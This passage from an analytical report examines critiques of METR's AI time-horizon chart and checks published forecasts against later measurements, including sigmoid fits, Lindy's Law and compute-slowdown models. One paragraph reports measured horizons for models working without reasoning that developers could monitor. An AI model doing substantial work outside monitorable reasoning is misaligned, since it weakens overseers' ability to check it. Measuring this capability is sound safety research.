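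Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve that all AIs share. The curve predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit more accurately than the straight line did, on all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these, the corrected horizon falls outside METR's original 95% interval.

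They don't dispute the exponential growth. Their analysis also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After they rescaled those scores to fit METR's axis, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart thus seems to track ability well, though the time labels on the lower part of its axis are somewhat unreliable.

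The same problem could occur with tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours, because nobody knows how their difficulty changes with human time. If there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises, a modest improvement in AIs could send the horizon from days to weeks. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the horizon could stall while AIs keep improving at the usual pace.

In some kinds of work, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, whatever the task's length. METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success at understanding videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues finding that human time predicts AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon for such work would be of little use for predicting which tasks an AI can do.

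### Unrealistic tasks and few testers

Critics have objected more to what people infer from the chart than to its statistics. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. He draws on Kwa and colleagues' own published list of ways their tasks differ from real work. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for value judgments. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require using a scarce resource well, and few penalize mistakes.

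METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its own research supports Witkin on this point. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original set, and they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than under automatic scoring. In an experiment listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

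METR's main defense is that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If so, the unrealistic tasks distort the height of the line much more than its slope. OpenAI's own work illustrates the gap in height. GPT-5 passed 50% success on METR's three-hour tasks in August 2025, but in October 2026 agents at OpenAI still succeeded at only 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

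Witkin also calls METR's human testers an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its researchers' peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. These credentials show that the testers are competent, but the sample could still be biased, because such people may well be faster than the average programmer. A larger and more varied group would make the horizons more precise.

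METR thinks its human times are, if anything, too long. Its testers start with no knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, whereas an employee who knows the code could do the same work faster. A two-hour horizon therefore covers tasks that an experienced team member might finish in much less time. These biases push in different directions, and METR can't tell from its data which is larger.

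### Why 50%

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the Mythos result in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that 50% is an arbitrary and low bar because unreliability has been the key problem with generative AI. He also says that the chart covers only software tasks, and that much of the recent progress probably came from tools such as code interpreters rather than from larger models. His point about tools concerns the cause of the trend and wouldn't make the measured horizons wrong.

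METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a very similar rate to the 50% horizons. Its formula implies equal rates if success falls off with task length equally fast for every AI, because the 80% horizon is then always the same fraction of the 50% horizon and the two lines are parallel. In the invented example, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, a gap of 2.3 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about ten months after the 50% horizon did.

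Some commentators had said that Mythos Preview broke the chart by solving nearly everything in it. Marcus replied that there is plenty of room left at an 80% success rate and even more at 95%. He is right, because if the 80% horizon is still a fifth of the 50% horizon, an AI at the 16-hour limit would have an 80% horizon of just over three hours, and METR has many more tasks of that length. But by the same arithmetic, switching to 80% would postpone the problem by only about ten months.

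Horizons at higher success rates are harder to measure. The invented AI, whose 50% horizon is two hours, has a 99% horizon of 38 seconds. METR says that measuring 99% horizons would require many more tasks, and that these tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time reliably. Faulty tasks would also matter more. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no AI could score 99%.

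METR expects the true trend at higher reliability to look much like the trends at 50% and 80%. Marcus objects that without data at 95% or 99%, we don't know that those curves will keep rising. METR's expectation is reasonable, but it depends on a formula that nobody has tested at those levels. The missing data matters most for work that nobody will check, where a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what one can safely delegate. It matters less when mistakes are easy to spot, because the user can have the AI try again.

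An AI can be dependable on particular tasks even if its average success rate on tasks of that length is 50%. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an AI's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, with the success rates that METR's curve predicts, this would have happened only about 60% of the time. Users still have difficulty knowing in advance which tasks an AI will do dependably.

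### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. The new task set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original tasks, as well as more open-ended ones. Capabilities continued to grow exponentially on work that software can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

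Models did less well on tasks that need judgment, which METR chose because they are relevant to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR. But these grades only rank models and don't measure the gaps between them, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

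Part of the difference may come from reinforcement learning. Developers can't easily use it to train models on decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because success is hard to define and may take months to confirm. Such work is hard to measure for the same reasons. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

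## Forecasts made from the time-horizon line and how they fared

METR first published its chart in March 2025, so forecasts based on it have been tested over months rather than decades. Several have already proved wrong, some predicting too little progress and others too much.

### A sigmoid fitted in February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve:

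h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁·d + δ₂)).

Here h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing of the rise. In the best fit, the inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so we can estimate the ceiling of this one. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures at the time as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, from July. A curve passing between them would be at about 1.7 hours at the inflection point in early June, so its ceiling would be about 3.4 hours.

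The result depends on fitting hours instead of the logarithm of hours. On METR's logarithmic scale, predicting half the true horizon counts as the same error whether the true horizon is two minutes or two hours. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizon itself. Measured in minutes, predicting one minute instead of two then adds 1 to the total, while predicting one hour instead of two adds 3,600. The handful of models from 2025 therefore almost entirely determine the shape of the curve, despite the six years of earlier data.

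They also tried a model in which two technologies, the base model and the ability to reason, multiply each other's effect. The table gives the average squared error of each fit. The last column gives the square root of that error, assuming the horizons are in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit was designed to match | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizon | 27 | 5 minutes |
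| Two sigmoids | Success on each task | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithm of horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two flexible curves (splines) | Success on each task | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials | Success on each task | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The gap between 27 and 340 doesn't settle which curve is better. All the errors are in-sample, so each curve was tested on the same models used to fit it. Only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimize this particular error, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. The product of two exponentials in the bottom row can imitate a single exponential almost perfectly by making the contribution of reasoning tiny, yet its error is more than eight times that of METR's curve. The errors in the table thus depend heavily on what each curve was fitted to match.

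The paper also contains a theorem about products of sigmoids (S-curves). Suppose capability is the product of several technologies that each follow an S-curve, with inflection points at equal intervals. At first they all grow exponentially, and their growth rates add. Each time one levels off, the total growth rate drops. Once the last one passes its inflection point, the product is within a factor of four of its ceiling. If three technologies each grow 2.7-fold per period, their product grows about 20-fold per period at first, then 7.4-fold, then 2.7-fold, and then stops growing.

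A series of S-curves can therefore look like one long exponential. But growth slows at every step in the theorem, while METR's line has become steeper since 2023. The fitted two-part model can speed up, because reasoning contributes nothing until the first reasoning models appear. The theorem also assumes a last technology. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that progress would continue if another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning arrived, and they leave others to judge how likely that is.

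METR's measurements already cast doubt on the single sigmoid when the paper appeared. According to its list of updates, METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to the chart on December 19, 2025, with a horizon of around five hours. On February 20, 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, it added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentage gives 5.3 hours, which is at the bottom of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 alone doesn't quite rule out the curve, but Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours or more is at least three times the adjusted ceiling.

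The two-part model's forecast held up longer. It put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and stayed close to METR's exponential until July, then leveled off. METR's original chart can't be used to test that leveling off because it ended with Mythos Preview in May. In November, Kinniment and colleagues used new, longer tasks and found no plateau in work that software can check.

Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their exercise is better evidence that sigmoid fits are fragile. METR, which warns about this problem on its website, had fitted a logistic curve to most of the same models and found an inflection point far in the future.

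### Scott Alexander's default for unexplained trends

In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for people who concluded too early that a trend was a sigmoid. Second place goes to the solar projections in Hoekstra's chart, and third to United Nations forecasts that repeatedly show falling birth rates leveling off. Alexander treats the paper's curve as a prediction, which is too harsh given the paper's stated aim.

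Alexander then proposes a default for people who don't know what drives a trend. It is Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. If someone comes across a trend at a random point in its life, the share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A trend that has lasted t years ends within the next s years only if that share is already above t/(t + s). The chance of this is

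1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s).

If the era of large-scale training began in 2019, it is seven years old in 2026. The chance that the trend ends within two more years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and the chance that it ends within seven more is 50%. The median remaining time is therefore seven years, but the average under this formula is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. The formula assumes a Pareto distribution, and Alexander admits that he doesn't know what that assumption means for AI.

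The answer depends on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Years until 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| 2023 | 3 | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% |

Alexander mentions both 2017 and 2019, which give similar results. But he also states the rule in terms of the time since a trend last changed shape, and METR's line seems to have steepened around 2024. Taken literally, his rule then gives a 50% chance of another change within two years. That change could be a further acceleration, so neither 22% nor 50% is the chance of a slowdown.

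The other assumption is that the forecaster knows nothing about the causes. A forecaster who knows them could do much better, as solar power shows. After 25 years of growth in yearly installations, the rule gives only a 1 in 26 (4%) chance that growth would end in 2026. BloombergNEF, which knew about China's new payment rules, had forecast the decline by December 2025, though not its full size. One surprise doesn't prove that the rule is wrong in general, especially since this report uses solar power as an example because the trend broke.

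People know a fair amount about the chips, power and spending behind AI, but much less about why scaling works or how long researchers will keep finding new methods. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is the best basis for a forecast. He uses Lindy's Law mainly to argue that anyone who predicts an imminent plateau should either offer a model of the causes or explain why they depart from the default. That is reasonable, but the default is much weaker than a prediction that the line will continue. Even if the trend is dated from 2019, Lindy's Law gives it only a 50% chance of lasting until 2033.

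### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some forecasters expected the line to steepen sooner than it did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached 8 hours six months later. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, so progress had sped up but had not made a great leap.

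*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, used a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the curve reached 4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, so the commenter couldn't see how any model would be eight times better that year. No model was, but Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. The forecast had looked hopeless in August 2025, but it was only about four months late.

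In 2026, forecasts were more often too low than too high. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Opus 4.5, the best model at the time, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, gave slightly less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up recently, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

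Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative, although no measurement had passed it. Opus 4.6's measured time horizon was 12 hours, below her 20th percentile, and the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, would have meant almost no progress since Opus 4.5. She gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR's set had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

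Her new guess was that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Starting from 12 hours on March 5, the horizon would reach 59 hours by December 31 if it doubled every 131 days, METR's rate since 2023, and 125 hours if it doubled every 89 days, the rate since 2024. Both of her forecasts are above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, so they can't be checked against the original chart.

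Cotra also questions whether hours of solo human work will remain a meaningful unit. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging task, but they can divide a month-long project into parts. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of almost any length, with some copies planning and others carrying out the parts. The time horizon would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Cotra doubts that this division of labor will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. A colleague of hers suggested instead measuring how long a large team would need, since extra people can't shorten a task that has to be done in sequence.

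Researchers also estimate horizons for models that must answer at once, without writing out any reasoning that developers could monitor. GPT-5.5's horizon under this condition was about 3 minutes, with an interval from under a minute to about an hour. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, did far better than the earlier trend suggested, but nobody could say by how much because it scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 question sets, too high to show its limits.

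A curve fitted to Astra's results on the 31 sets with short answers gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours, with no upper bound on the interval. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, or 5 to 13 times GPT-5.5's horizon. One critic objected that Astra might well solve many two-hour tasks, so the upper end of the interval comes from the assumption rather than the data. Astra equaled or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, so the direction of the change is much clearer than its size.

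Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were also too low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR's investigation of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Greenblatt had earlier considered a scenario for 2025 that turned out to be too fast.

### What happens if compute grows more slowly

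All these forecasts extend a line that plots time horizon against date. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) instead try to predict how that line would bend if developers' computing power grew more slowly.

They assume that the horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and efficiency A. If the relation is a power law with exponent γ, then

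growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A).

Efficiency improves through experiments, and experiments also need compute. In a standard economic model of research, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, where λ measures the benefit of more experiments and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, the result is

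growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

In the model, horizon growth is a constant multiple of compute growth, g, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. Slower compute growth slows horizon growth through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. The model leaves out human researchers, but when Whitfill and colleagues included them, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

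The researchers tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. On logarithmic axes, horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over a 10,000-fold range, though the line flattened a little at the highest levels of compute. They estimated the exponent γ at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The evidence covers only two families, and the researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks.

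Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, an AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the straight line implies. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the line implies.

The higher reliability is delayed more because it takes more doublings to reach. Suppose the horizon doubles twice a year from the start of 2026 to the end of 2028, six doublings in all, and once every two years after that. The slowdown delays a goal seven doublings away by a year and a half, from the middle of 2029 to the end of 2030. It delays a goal nine doublings away by four and a half years, from the middle of 2030 to the end of 2034. If returns to compute also diminish, as the slight flattening may indicate, the delays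 grow. In that version of the model, even a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

Progress in 2026 has weakened the forecast for 50% reliability, which started from the 2019 to 2025 trend of doubling every seven months. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon. At 131 days per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, before the slowdown in compute begins. The same calculation for 80% reliability, starting from a 4-hour horizon, gives early 2028. If growth continues at this rate, the slowdown would delay longer horizons but might come too late to delay these two milestones much.

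The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress takes off without more compute, because it assumes that compute rather than labor limits research. METR's finding that AI's own contribution explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against that assumption, but doesn't refute it, because compute was still growing fast during the acceleration.

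Some forecasters reply that a simple line against time has beaten models of inputs before. One of them plotted the progress of computer chips up to 2010 against the industry's revenue and investment, and found that a straight line fitted less well than it did against the calendar year. Cumulative investment gave a better fit than yearly investment, but still a slightly worse one than the calendar year. On this view, many forces push progress above or below the trend, and they roughly cancel out until one of them becomes very large. One objection is that if a huge cut in investment would knock progress off the trend, a moderate cut should also slow it somewhat.

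The chip comparison is a weak guide to a slowdown in compute growth. It uses, in hindsight, the most famous long-lived trend in technology, and forecasters in 1990 couldn't have known that trend would last. Also, as with Wright's law and Moore's Law, the two methods give clearly different answers only when the growth of the input changes sharply, which hasn't yet happened during METR's trend.

### Shorter horizons at OpenAI and Google

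A forecast can also be right about METR's tasks but wrong about ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI agents succeed at tasks that employees give them, sorted by how long each task would take a person. The writer Ramez Naam uses these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do on the job.

Naam calculated in November 2026 that agents were 80% reliable on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He compared these horizons with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The estimates were 41 times the actual horizon for Google and 33 times for OpenAI, or roughly 6 and 9 hours.

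OpenAI's November report allows a rough check. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a logistic curve of the kind METR uses through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
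| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% matches Naam's partly by luck, because it comes from extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes and includes none of his adjustments.

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, within the range of METR's doubling times. The 80% horizon rose by only about 30% in seven months and at that rate would take 19 months to double. Naam reports that workplace progress is far slower than the forecasts and that the gap is widening. That seems right at 80% reliability, but at 50% the growth was close to METR's trend. METR found similar growth at both levels on its own tasks, so OpenAI's data suggest that reliability is lagging behind in real work.

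OpenAI's capability scores would have led a forecaster to expect somewhat more growth in the time horizon. Its internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. At five points per doubling, the horizon should have doubled 1.9 times in seven months. The implied 50% horizon doubled 1.4 times, and the 80% horizon only 0.4 times.

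All of these rates could be off because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. If researchers moved from an even split between the two to 70% monitoring, the overall success rate would rise from 52% to 63% without any improvement in the agents. In its September report, OpenAI says researchers were using agents markedly more for monitoring and technical help, two of the kinds of work agents do best. But it also says researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower success rates and hide some of the progress.

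The same report used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours. OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series.

Part of the gap between METR's tasks and office work exists because METR's testers are new to each project. Naam mentions estimates that this could account for up to a factor of ten, so a job that takes a newcomer ten hours might take someone inside the company one hour. He points out that his gaps are larger than a factor of ten.

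The allowance still affects how much we can learn about forecasts from his comparison. At METR's rate of 131 days per doubling, a gap of 33 to 41 times equals nearly two years of progress. The full allowance divides that gap by ten, leaving 3.3 to 4.1 times, or seven to nine months. It is unclear whether OpenAI's figures deserve the full allowance, because OpenAI sorted tasks by estimated human time and did not measure how long its researchers would have taken. Converting the gap into months or years also assumes that workplace horizons double as fast as METR's, but at 80% reliability they did not between March and October.
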